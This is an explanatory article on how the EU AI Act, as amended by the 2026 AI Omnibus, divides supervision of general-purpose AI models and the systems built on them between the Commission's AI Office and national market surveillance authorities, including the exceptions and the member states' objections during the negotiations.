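# How the EU AI Office and national authorities share oversight of general-purpose AI, and how incident reports inform it

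## What does the EU AI Act regulate, and which bodies enforce it?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it in 2024. It applies to companies that offer AI in the EU wherever they are based, including American and Chinese laboratories. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026.

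The Act has one set of rules for large AI models and another for the products that people make with them. The European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises the models, while authorities in the 27 member states supervise most of the products. Because people usually use a model through a product, a flaw in the model may well first appear as odd behaviour in one product, where the national authority that sees it has no power over the model. Oversight therefore depends a good deal on national and EU officials sharing information.

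### Models and systems

Suppose a company with fifteen employees sells a hiring tool. Employers upload job applications, and the tool ranks the applicants. Training its own language model would cost far more than the company is ever likely to earn, so it pays a large laboratory for access to one. It sends the model the text of each application and instructions about what the employer is looking for, then turns the answers into a ranked list. The company itself supplies the instructions, a database, a screen for the recruiter and perhaps some checks on the output.

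The laboratory's part is a *general-purpose AI model*. In the definitions that the European Commission's *Article 3* sets out, this is a model that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different applications. The model that ranks job applicants may at the same moment be writing software for a bank. What the small company sells is an *AI system*: a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or other content. Callaghan Innovation's *General-purpose AI*, a fact sheet from New Zealand's innovation agency, has a simpler way of putting it, for systems of this kind: a system is a model plus additional components such as software and a user interface. (Plenty of AI systems contain no general-purpose model at all. The Act covers those too.)

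The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that a laboratory uses only for research, development or prototyping before releasing them.

The Act assigns duties by role, and the hiring tool involves three organisations. A *provider* develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and offers it under its own name, for money or for free. The laboratory is the provider of the model, and the small company is the provider of the hiring tool. Because the tool contains a model, the company is also a *downstream provider*. The employer who uses the tool to fill a vacancy is a *deployer*, meaning a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes.

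One firm can hold several of these roles. A laboratory that sells a chatbot running on its own model is the provider of both the model and the chatbot. Legally, it is also its own downstream provider, though people mostly use that term for a company that builds on another company's model.

### High-risk systems

The Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. It bans a few practices, including certain kinds of social scoring. It requires transparency from some other systems, such as chatbots, whose users must be told that they are talking to a machine. Its strictest requirements apply to *high-risk systems*. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways, both set out in full in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

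An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. Under product law, it is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent check before sale. AI in medical devices often qualifies this way. A system can also be high-risk because of its use, if that use is on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, a reprint of a European Parliament statement, lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management among them. The hiring tool is presumably high-risk because employment is on the list.

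A system on the high-risk list is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. A tool that only sorted job applications into folders by vacancy might qualify. A tool that ranks applicants probably would not, even if a company argued that the ranking only prepares for a recruiter's decision, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, includes the automated evaluation of how well someone is likely to perform at work. A provider that relies on the exception has to write down its reasoning before selling the system, and has to register.

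High-risk status requires the company to manage risks throughout the tool's life, test the tool before sale and keep technical documentation. This is difficult because the company did not choose the model's training data and knows the model's weaknesses only from outside. The Act partly addresses this by requiring the company and the laboratory to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the laboratory will supply, which must be enough for the company to meet its obligations. The Omnibus, in the official text on EUR-Lex, made a breach of this duty punishable by a fine.

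### Models with systemic risk

According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information and give it to the authorities or to downstream providers, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content it used to train the model.

A smaller group are *models with systemic risk*, which are, roughly, models whose capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm. The Commission's examples include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that escapes human control. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, protect them against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents, meaning failures that lead to grave harm such as a death.

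The legal test is whether the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These are hard to measure, so under the text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a single multiplication. A good data-centre chip can perform about 10^15 of them per second, so it would need a little over 300 years to reach the threshold. Ten thousand such chips would need about twelve days if they never sat idle, and in practice a good deal longer.

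A model whose training compute reaches the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. The provider may then argue that the model's actual capabilities pose no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports from the Commission's guidelines. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. Both corrections seem necessary because training compute is at best a proxy for ability, and it becomes a worse one as laboratories learn to train better models with less of it. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when technical progress has made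 it outdated.

The "high-risk" label depends on what a system is for, while "systemic risk" depends on what a model can do. The hiring tool would be high-risk even on a modest model, and an app that suggests recipes does not become high-risk by running on one of the most powerful models in the world.

### Where market surveillance comes from

The national authorities that enforce the Act are called *market surveillance authorities*, a term from product-safety law. Before a manufacturer may sell a medical device in the EU, for example, it has to show that the device meets the legal requirements, in many cases to an independent testing body. It can then sell the device throughout the EU without asking each government for permission. In return, public authorities check goods already on sale and can order the seller to fix them or take them back. These later checks are called market surveillance,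 and Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 is the EU's general law on them.

The AI Act adopts this framework and much of its vocabulary, including "importers", "distributors" and "recalls", though recalling an AI system can consist of disabling it. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, the authorities can monitor systems remotely, obtain a provider's documents, data sets and source code, request corrections and impose penalties. Other bodies are responsible for checks before sale. Each state has a *notifying authority*, which approves the independent bodies that examine AI systems but does not examine systems itself.

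The hiring tool fits this scheme fairly well because it has a seller and a stated purpose, so an inspector can check whether it does what the seller promised without discriminating. A general-purpose model fits less well because it has no single purpose to test against, and much of what goes wrong may depend on what other companies have done with it. This is arguably a good reason to have separate rules for models and one supervisor for all of them.

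### The bodies

The Act defines the *AI Office* as a function of the European Commission, not an independent agency, and every reference to the Office in the Act is legally a reference to the Commission. The Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. It also supervises some AI systems, mainly those that run on a model from the same company and those that form part of the largest online platforms, and it drafts guidelines and codes of practice. In 2026 it opened a channel through which downstream providers can report suspected breaches by the companies whose models they use.

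Each member state must have at least one market surveillance authority. It may have several, since many governments prefer to leave AI in banking or medicine to the regulators who already know those fields. One authority must serve as the *single point of contact*, but not every state had named one by spring 2026. In Germany it is the Bundesnetzagentur, the regulator for telecoms and energy networks. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact*, its tasks are mostly coordination. It keeps the contact details of the other German authorities, handles information from the AI Office and other states, and files the reports that the other authorities do not file themselves.

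The *AI Board* has one representative from each member state, and the AI Office attends its meetings. The Board can only give advice and help national authorities coordinate. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Marcelin (2026) calls the whole structure a hybrid, with central enforcement for models and national enforcement for systems. Marcelin also cites researchers who worry that national enforcement will be uneven across countries.

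The *scientific panel* provides technical advice. It consists of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Most work at universities, and no country may have more than three. They help the AI Office evaluate and classify models, and assist national authorities on request. The panel's one formal power is to send the AI Office a *qualified alert* if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. An alert requires a simple majority of the members, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). A separate advisory forum lets companies, civil society and academics give advice on a wider range of subjects.

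Finally, the *European Data Protection Supervisor*, which already enforces privacy rules in the EU's own institutions, acts as the market surveillance authority for the AI systems those institutions use. If the European Parliament used the hiring tool to recruit staff, the Supervisor, rather than a national authority, would oversee that use.

### When the rules apply

The Act applies in stages, and the Omnibus postponed the later dates. Article 113 sets the dates for duties on new models and on high-risk systems, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* reproduces the article as amended.

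| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, including by fines |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems on the list of sensitive uses, such as hiring tools |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

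Providers of new models therefore had a year in which the duties applied to them but the Commission could not yet punish a breach. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reported that the third date was meant to give providers of older models time to adapt them. The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 for the listed uses. The Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and many of the national authorities were late.

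At the end of 2026, the laboratory in the example already answers to the AI Office for any model it has released since August 2025, while the hiring company's main obligations are still at least a year away. A high-risk system already on the market when those obligations start to apply becomes subject to them only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company that launched its tool in the autumn of 2027 and sold it only to private employers could in principle leave it unchanged and stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely. It is doubtful that this would work in practice, because laboratories often retire old models and release new ones, and a company that replaces the model under its hiring tool may struggle to argue that the design has stayed the same.

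## Who supervises a model, and who supervises a product built on it?

The AI Office supervises the laboratory that provides the model behind the hiring tool, and a national authority supervises the small company that provides the tool. Other products are harder to assign because the AI Office also supervises some AI systems, and the rule for which ones has exceptions.

Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V", which sets out the duties of model providers, and requires it to entrust this work to the AI Office (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*). No national authority can enforce those duties, even against a provider headquartered in the same city.

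Article 75(1), which the Omnibus rewrote, deals with AI systems. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office has exclusive power over two groups of them:

- systems that run on a general-purpose model, if the same provider developed both the model and the system, or if the two providers belong to the same *undertaking* (roughly, the same business, which can include several companies);
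- systems that form all or part of a very large online platform or search engine, meaning a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

The same-provider rule depends on where the model came from, but the platform rule applies regardless of the model's origin, even if the system contains no general-purpose model. The PPC Land trade-press report *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* counts ranking systems and automated bidding for advertisements among the software that the AI Office now supervises.

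National authorities supervise all other systems, except those of the EU's own institutions. This principle dates from 2024 and appears in the Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 161* reproduces: "In all other cases, national market surveillance authorities remain responsible". This large group includes systems built on narrow models, which can do only one kind of task, and systems whose makers get their model from an unrelated company. Some of these systems are themselves general-purpose products, as the Commission reminded member states in slides that appear in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). A start-up's chatbot built on a rented model is one example.

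If the model causes the hiring tool to consistently rank women below equally qualified men, the national authority can test the tool and order the hiring company to fix it, but it cannot find the laboratory in breach of Chapter V. The Commission made the same distinction for regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised schemes for testing AI systems. According to its slides in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026), a national sandbox can test how a model behaves as part of a system, because safety, bias and robustness often depend on the model, but it should not assess whether the model complies with the rules for models.

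### The four exceptions

Some systems stay with national authorities even though one provider made both the model and the system. According to recital 31 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), this is mainly because specialised regulators already supervise certain sectors. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law that give the reasons for it. They guide interpretation but create no duties.) All four exceptions apply to the same-provider rule, and none apply to the platform rule.

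One exception covers AI systems "related to" products under the safety laws in Annex I, which include the laws on medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus moved machinery from Section A of the annex to Section B. The exception therefore still covers machinery, though few of the Act's own duties still apply to it.

"Related to" is a loose phrase. A system in a regulated product is high-risk only under fairly strict conditions, but the exception does not mention high risk. Annex I also includes the law on radio equipment, which covers every smartphone. If a phone maker builds an assistant into its phones and runs it on its own model, the exception, read literally, might cover the assistant as "related to" the phone. That would return one of the most widely used kinds of AI to national authorities. The recital supports a narrower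 reading, since radio equipment inspectors have no special knowledge of chatbots. That reading seems more likely, but the text does not settle it.

Another exception covers critical infrastructure, in point 2 of Annex III, which means safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A further exception covers the administration of justice, for example a system that helps a judge research the law. It does not cover democratic processes, which are also in point 8 of Annex III. If a laboratory built a system on its own model to influence how people vote, the AI Office would therefore supervise it.

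The exception for certain public bodies and financial institutions is the worst drafted of the four. It covers systems "provided by law enforcement authorities, border management authorities and financial institutions", but only "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)". Paragraph 6 covers only financial institutions, as the European Commission's *Article 74* shows, while the police and border authorities come under paragraph 8. Read literally, the exception would therefore never apply to the police. A court would probably apply the condition only to financial institutions, since the legislators would hardly have named the police in an exception that could never apply to them.

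This exception also depends on who provides the system, while those for infrastructure and justice depend only on its purpose. If a laboratory sells a police force an investigation tool that runs on the laboratory's own model, the laboratory is the provider, so the AI Office supervises it. The exception applies to a police force only if the force has developed a general-purpose model itself. Austria's delegation called that "possible, even likely" in its comments on a draft of the Omnibus (Council of the EU, 2026).

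The Commission's summary of the exceptions is incomplete. PPC Land noticed that the AI Office's complaint form lists Annex I and points 2 and 8 of Annex III, but omits the police, border authorities and financial institutions, and does not limit point 8 to justice. Someone with a complaint about a bank could easily send it to the wrong place. This should do little harm, because the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* says the AI Office can forward a complaint to a national authority if the complainant agrees.

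### Companies that use a system

Where the AI Office has exclusive power over a system, that power covers the system's provider. It covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking. For example, the AI Office supervises a laboratory's personnel department's use of the laboratory's own assistant, while a national authority supervises a bakery's use of the same assistant.

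One product can therefore have two supervisors. Suppose an advertiser makes a deepfake with the image generator of a very large platform. The platform, as provider, must ensure that the image carries a machine-readable mark, and the AI Office enforces this duty. The advertiser, as deployer, must disclose that the image is artificial, which a national authority enforces. If the image circulates without any label, both the platform and the advertiser may have breached their duties.

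### Six cases

The table applies these rules to six products and shows only who supervises the products. Under Article 88, the AI Office supervises the duties attached to any general-purpose model in a product, whoever supervises the product.

| Product | Supervisor | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's own chatbot | AI Office | "developed by the same provider" |
| A hiring tool on another company's model | National authority | "In all other cases" |
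| A medical device on its maker's own model | National authority | "related to products" under Annex I |
| An assistant inside a very large platform | AI Office | "integrated into" |
| A bank's credit scorer on the bank's own model | National financial supervisor | "fall under Article 74(6)" |
| An agent that the model's developer sells to an unrelated employer | AI Office for the developer, national authority for the employer | "only when they are also the provider" |

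A company that puts its own model into its own product has both sets of duties, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains. For the chatbot, the AI Office supervises both. It would also supervise both if the company sold a hiring tool built on its own model, because employment is not among the exceptions. Austria's delegation had argued that no high-risk system could fall to the AI Office, because a high-risk system needs a specific purpose and a general-purpose system has none. The final text rules this out by setting duties for providers of "high-risk AI systems subject to the competence of the AI Office".

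The small company that sells the hiring tool did not develop the model and does not belong to the laboratory's undertaking, so the same-provider rule does not apply. A national authority supervises the company and the employers who use the tool. Two hiring tools that do the same job can therefore have different supervisors, depending on whether the seller trained the underlying model.

Many medical devices run on a narrow model, such as one that only reads X-rays. The same-provider rule never applies to these devices, so national authorities supervise them. The exception matters when a maker has trained a general-purpose model and put it into, say, a device that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. The AI Office then supervises the model, and a national authority supervises the device. The Commission has proposed moving medical devices to Section B of Annex I as well. That would change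 the maker's duties, but a national authority would still supervise the device under Article 75(1), because Section B is also part of Annex I.

**The assistant inside a platform.** The designated services include Facebook, YouTube, LinkedIn, TikTok and Google Search, and it makes no difference whose model the assistant uses. It need not even be the platform's own product. If LinkedIn built the small company's hiring tool into its recruitment pages, the AI Office would supervise the company for that version, while a national authority supervised the version that the company sells directly to employers. (If LinkedIn offered the tool under its own name, LinkedIn would probably become the provider.)

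Under recital 32 of the Omnibus, officials overseeing these systems begin with the risk assessments, countermeasures and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires of the platform. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act. Officials can use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

It is not clear how closely a system must be connected to a platform to count as "integrated". Google Play is a designated platform, but an app that people merely download from it presumably does not count, because otherwise the AI Office would supervise a large share of Europe's consumer apps. The platform rule also has no exceptions, which is awkward. A symptom checker that qualifies as a medical device falls outside the same-provider rule, but if a very large search engine includes it in its results page, the platform rule seems to put it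 under the AI Office's supervision anyway.

In February 2026, Ireland's delegation asked who would supervise a credit-scoring system that runs on its provider's own model. Under the final text, the national financial supervisor would do so through Article 74(6) if three conditions are met: EU financial law regulates the institution, the system is high-risk, and its sale or use is in "direct connection" with the institution's financial services. The credit-scoring system should qualify, since scoring individuals' creditworthiness is on the high-risk list. Article 74(7), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows a member state to choose a different authority in appropriate circumstances.

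The exception may not cover other software at the same bank. The high-risk list explicitly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. If the bank ran a fraud detector on the same model as its credit scorer, the detector would fall outside Article 74(6), and the AI Office would supervise it. The same is true of an ordinary customer-service chatbot. A bank that rents its model avoids this complication because the same-provider rule does not apply to it.

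In December 2025 the Commission told member states that no AI system counts as high-risk until Article 6, which contains the tests for high risk, applies. For credit scorers that date is now 2 December 2027. On a strict reading, the scorer does not fall under Article 74(6) until then, and the AI Office supervises it in the meantime. This seems unintended, but it matters only for rules that already apply, such as the ban on social scoring.

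An AI agent is software that takes actions as well as answering questions, for example by sending emails or changing records. The European Commission treats agents as ordinary AI systems, which typically contain a general-purpose model. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an overview by the law firm CMS, warned that "difficult problems" could arise where the same company provides the agent and the model. In that case, the AI Office supervises the developer, and a national authority supervises an unrelated employer that uses the agent. If the agent sends confidential personnel files to the wrong people, it can be hard to tell whether the developer designed it badly or the employer gave it too much access, and neither supervisor has authority over both companies.

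Under Article 25, an organisation that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the role of provider. An employer that adapts the agent to rank job applicants may therefore become the provider of a hiring system built on another company's model, and a national authority would then supervise it for the provider's duties as well. It is debatable whether typing an instruction into the agent is enough to change its purpose. The answer may depend largely on what the developer's own instructions allow.

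### Companies in the same group

Large technology groups divide their work among many legal entities, so one subsidiary might train a model while another sells the assistant built on it in Europe. The 2024 text referred only to the same provider, so such a group could have argued that the subsidiaries were separate providers and that a national authority should supervise the assistant. It might also have chosen its supervisor by choosing which subsidiary made the sale. The words "providers forming part of the same undertaking" rule out that argument.

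They also make the meaning of "undertaking" important, but neither Article 75 nor recital 31 defines it. In comments that the Council of the EU collected in February 2026, two governments asked for a clearer text. The Czech delegation pointed out that the Act's article on fines uses the word for a single person, the offender. Italy's delegation warned that member states might interpret it differently and come into conflict with the AI Office over who was responsible. It suggested that "group" might be a better word if the aim was to include all the companies "within the same economic perimeter". The legislators kept "undertaking".

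"Undertaking" in Article 75 cannot have the narrow meaning that worried the Czech delegation. If an undertaking were always a single company, two providers could never be part of the same one, and the new words would have no effect. Early readers have adopted something close to the Italian suggestion. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, writes of a provider "belonging to the same group" in *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, and Orrick writes of the "same group of undertakings".

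These readings all give the same result for a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiaries, but they could differ where ownership is partial. In EU competition law, an undertaking is an economic unit, which can consist of a parent and the companies over whose conduct it has decisive influence. Suppose a software company owns 30 percent of a laboratory and sells an assistant that runs on the laboratory's models. A stake of that size usually does not bring decisive influence, but special voting rights or a close commercial agreement might change that. A joint venture between two large groups would be even harder to classify. The AI Office and the national authorities would need to know a good deal about the companies' ownership and contracts before they could tell which of them should supervise the assistant.

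A takeover can also change who supervises a product, even if the product stays the same. If the laboratory bought the fifteen-person hiring company, supervision of the tool would move from a national authority to the AI Office.

### When fine-tuning makes a company a model provider

Companies often *fine-tune* a model they did not build, which means training it further on their own data. The hiring company might do this with thousands of past job applications. If fine-tuning made the company the provider of a general-purpose model, the duties in Chapter V would apply to the company, and the AI Office would enforce them.

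A company that modifies another company's general-purpose AI model usually does not become a provider itself. The European Commission set out its approach in July 2025, in *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The company becomes a provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. The main indication is that the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. The company's duties are then limited to the modification. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the test applies only to downstream companies. A laboratory's own model legally remains the same model however much the laboratory fine-tunes it.

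If a downstream company does not know how much computation the original model took and cannot estimate it, the company uses fixed figures instead. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives these as a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. A thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second would take about 39 days to reach the higher figure but only a little over nine hours to reach the lower one, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

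The fixed figures can be much stricter than the normal test. If a laboratory used 5 × 10^26 operations to train its model, a third of that would be about 1.7 × 10^26, fifty times the fixed figure for models with systemic risk. A company that knew the laboratory's number could do fifty times as much fine-tuning before becoming a provider as one that did not, so downstream companies have a strong reason to ask for the number.

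A company can also become a model provider without training anything. If the original developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU, but another company builds the model into a product for the EU market, the second company counts as the model's provider under the guidelines.

This makes it unclear who supervises the product. If the hiring company fine-tunes the model heavily enough to cross the threshold, it becomes the provider of both a general-purpose model and the hiring tool that runs on it, so the same-provider rule would seem to move supervision of the tool to the AI Office. But the rule requires that the same provider *developed* the model, and another company did most of that work. A company that has others develop a model for it can also be a provider, which gives the AI Office an argument for supervising the tool. That argument is weaker if the company took a model whose developer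 had excluded the EU, since it neither developed nor commissioned the model. The guidelines concern the duties of model providers, not the division of supervision under Article 75, and the Commission wrote them a year before the current version of that article took effect.

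## Why did the 2026 amendments move supervision to the AI Office, and who objected?

Under the 2024 version of the Act, the AI Office could already supervise AI systems, such as chatbots, whose provider had also developed the underlying model. Article 75(1) gave it "powers to monitor and supervise compliance" for these systems, along with all the powers of a market surveillance authority. The article did not specify whether national authorities kept their own powers over the same systems. The preamble suggested a single supervisor, since it presented the rule as a way to avoid overlapping responsibilities, but a preamble cannot remove an authority's powers. A national authority could therefore have argued that the ordinary market surveillance rules still let it investigate.

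The Omnibus settles that argument with the word "exclusively". It also introduced the platform rule, which had no equivalent in the 2024 article. Most of the dispute that followed was about whether national authorities should lose their powers, and over which systems.

### The case for a single supervisor

The change began with the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed on 19 November 2025 as part of a package meant to simplify EU digital law. It would have given the AI Office exclusive power over every AI system built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, except those related to products in Annex I, and over every AI system in a very large platform or search engine.

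In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission presented the transfer as a simplification, arguing that the delays with technical standards and national authorities could raise costs and slow innovation. It listed central oversight among the remedies. For AI systems built on the same provider's model, the proposal's preamble gives little reason beyond the aim to "strengthen the governance system". It is more specific about platforms. The Commission already enforces the Digital Services Act against them, so supervising their AI as well would let it apply both laws coherently. The Commission estimated that it would need 53 full-time posts for this work and for a new EU-level sandbox, 15 of which existing staff could fill, while member states would save money.

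The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and saw no alternatives that it could meaningfully compare. This is hard to accept, because the legislators could have kept the 2024 wording, shared the power between the EU and national authorities, or centralised only cross-border cases. Within months, governments had proposed versions of the last two. The memorandum is also brief on subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only if member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. The Commission reasoned that the EU had to amend the Act because the EU had adopted it, but this does not establish whether the EU or member states should supervise chatbots.

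Together, three arguments make a better case for the change than the memorandum does. First, an AI laboratory's chatbot is much the same product across the EU, so 27 national authorities could end up examining it separately and reaching conflicting conclusions. Second, few people know how to test the most capable models. The AI Office has to hire some of these people anyway for its work on models, while a small country might struggle to find even one. Third, if one company makes both the model and the chatbot, a supervisor with power over both can start investigating without first working out which is at fault.

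The arguments from consistency and scarce expertise apply equally to a popular chatbot built on another company's model, which the Omnibus leaves with national authorities. Only the argument about a single company explains why the law treats the two chatbots differently. All of these arguments also support giving powers to the AI Office more clearly than taking them away from other authorities. Exclusive supervision prevents contradictory orders and double fines, but if the AI Office does nothing, no other authority can enforce the Act against the provider.

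### What happens if the AI Office does not act?

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) raised this problem early, in a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, they saw benefits in centralisation but questioned whether a duty of "active cooperation" did enough to protect national authorities' capacity to act independently. They also warned that those authorities might be unable to step in where the AI Office had not acted or did not intend to, according to Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. In their press release, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) asked that the articles of the law clearly define the Office's role.

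The Council then made it easier for the AI Office not to act. Under EU procedure, the Council and Parliament each settle their own changes to a Commission proposal before negotiating a common text. In the Council, the government holding the presidency, Cyprus in early 2026, circulates compromise drafts for the other governments to comment on. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported that the first draft required the AI Office to open proceedings if it had a reasonable suspicion, while the second only allowed it to. Austria's delegation objected that market surveillance authorities have no such choice, since EU product law requires them to take corrective measures against non-compliance.

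The final law keeps the AI Office's discretion. This is defensible because an authority with limited staff has to choose its cases, but it makes the Office's exclusive authority harder to accept for a national authority that sees a problem and cannot act on it.

National authorities did gain a right to request action. Article 75(2a) of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets an authority with good reason to suspect a breach ask the AI Office to assess the matter. The Office must say within four months whether it will use its powers, and give reasons if it will not. The Council's draft of 5 March 2026 did not contain this right, so it was added fairly late. It partly addresses the joint opinion, but if the Office refuses, the national authority still cannot act. The data-protection bodies had also wanted an article confirming that the EDPS alone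 supervises the EU institutions' own systems under the new arrangement, but the legislators left that point in the preamble.

### Estonia and Ireland on centralisation

Governments had until 26 February 2026 to comment on the second draft, and 21 of them commented on some part of it. The Council of the EU collected the comments on Article 75, and not all of them were critical. Sweden's delegation, for example, supported several of the changes.

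Estonia's delegation called the transfer "legally questionable" on grounds of subsidiarity and proportionality. It asked why national authorities would be insufficient and complained that the AI Office's exclusive power applied regardless of a system's risk level or whether the case crossed a border. It proposed limiting that power to "cases involving cross-border aspects".

This limit might have changed little for the largest laboratories, since people use their chatbots in every member state. It would have mattered more for, say, an Estonian company that trained its own general-purpose model and sold an assistant only to Estonian schools. The AI Office now supervises such companies, and it is not obvious what supervision from Brussels adds. But a cross-border condition would have given companies something new to dispute at the start of every case.

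Ireland's delegation urged caution about further centralisation until there had been time to assess whether a similar division of powers under the Digital Services Act had worked. This seems reasonable, because the Commission had cited its role under that law as a reason for the platform rule but did not assess in its memorandum how well the division works. Ireland also has more at stake than most countries, because many of the largest platforms have their European headquarters there. Its delegation saw a threat to the country-of-origin principle, under which a company answers mainly to the authorities of the state where it is established.

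Ireland proposed that the AI Office supervise platform systems only where the authority in the company's home state had not already acted on the same infringement. Ireland described this as closer to the Digital Services Act, but that law gives priority to the Commission. Under Article 56, only the Commission can enforce the special duties of the largest platforms, and the home state can enforce their other duties only where the Commission has not opened proceedings for the same infringement.

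Neither government got the wording it wanted, as the final text has no cross-border condition and gives home states no priority. But it does meet some of their concerns. Estonia had objected to centralising supervision "without coordination mechanisms". The draft it was commenting on, the Council of the EU's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), already required the AI Office to notify the national authority before banning, restricting or recalling a system in that authority's market. The final law makes clear that the Office must announce its *intention* to do so. It also requires the Office to consult other authorities where appropriate, replacing "may" in the Council's drafts with "shall", as Austria had suggested.

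Ireland had pointed out that deployers' duties, such as disclosing deepfakes, fit well with national bodies' existing work on advertising. The February draft gave the AI Office exclusive power over platform systems without distinguishing providers from deployers. By 5 March, the Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2026) had limited that power over deployers to those that were also the provider or belonged to the same undertaking as the provider. Most advertisers therefore still answer to national authorities.

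### Police, courts and public benefits

Austria's delegation declared its "strong opposition" to a rule that overrode national supervision structures. It was particularly concerned about policing, migration, border control, and justice and democratic processes. Whoever supervises a police force's AI can learn a lot about how the force works and what data it holds. Austria argued that the supervisor must therefore be set up so that nobody else in the chain of command can use its powers to interfere with the police or the courts. It thought no EU authority could meet this condition, especially one that was not independent of political functions. The argument has some force because the AI Office is legally part of the Commission, which politicians lead.

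Austria also asked that the AI Office meet the Article 70 requirements for national authorities, which include independence and sufficient resources. The final law provides for adequate resources for the Office, but the article on the Office's powers does not extend the independence requirement to it.

Austria also wanted to keep the Act's bans under national enforcement, but its argument here was less convincing. It argued that market surveillance is designed around levels of risk and so is poorly suited to protecting fundamental rights, some of which deserve protection however unlikely the harm. National market surveillance authorities work within the same framework, however, so leaving the bans to them would not solve the problem. The legislators made no exception for the bans.

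The Netherlands proposed a milder solution, in which national authorities would keep their powers alongside the AI Office for systems used in policing, migration, justice, democratic processes and decisions about public benefits. The Council instead chose to give national authorities sole oversight of some systems, and the list of those systems grew during the negotiations.

| Text | Same-provider systems left to national authorities |
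|---|---|
| Commission proposal, 19 November 2025 | Systems related to products in Annex I |
| Second compromise, 12 February 2026 | Those, plus critical infrastructure |
| Third compromise, 5 March 2026 | Those, plus systems provided by police, border authorities, judicial authorities and financial institutions |
| Final law, 8 July 2026 | As on 5 March, but justice systems qualify whoever provides them, and financial institutions' systems only if they fall under Article 74(6) |

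The exception for critical infrastructure was already in the draft that governments commented on in February, so it cannot have resulted from their comments. The exceptions for police, border and judicial authorities appeared a week after the deadline, so the Austrian and Dutch comments probably influenced them.

The March draft also supports the view that the final law's reference to Article 74(6) limits only the exception for financial institutions, not the one for the police. Where the final law has that reference, the draft had "financial institutions subject to requirements" under EU financial services law, a condition that could not sensibly apply to the police.

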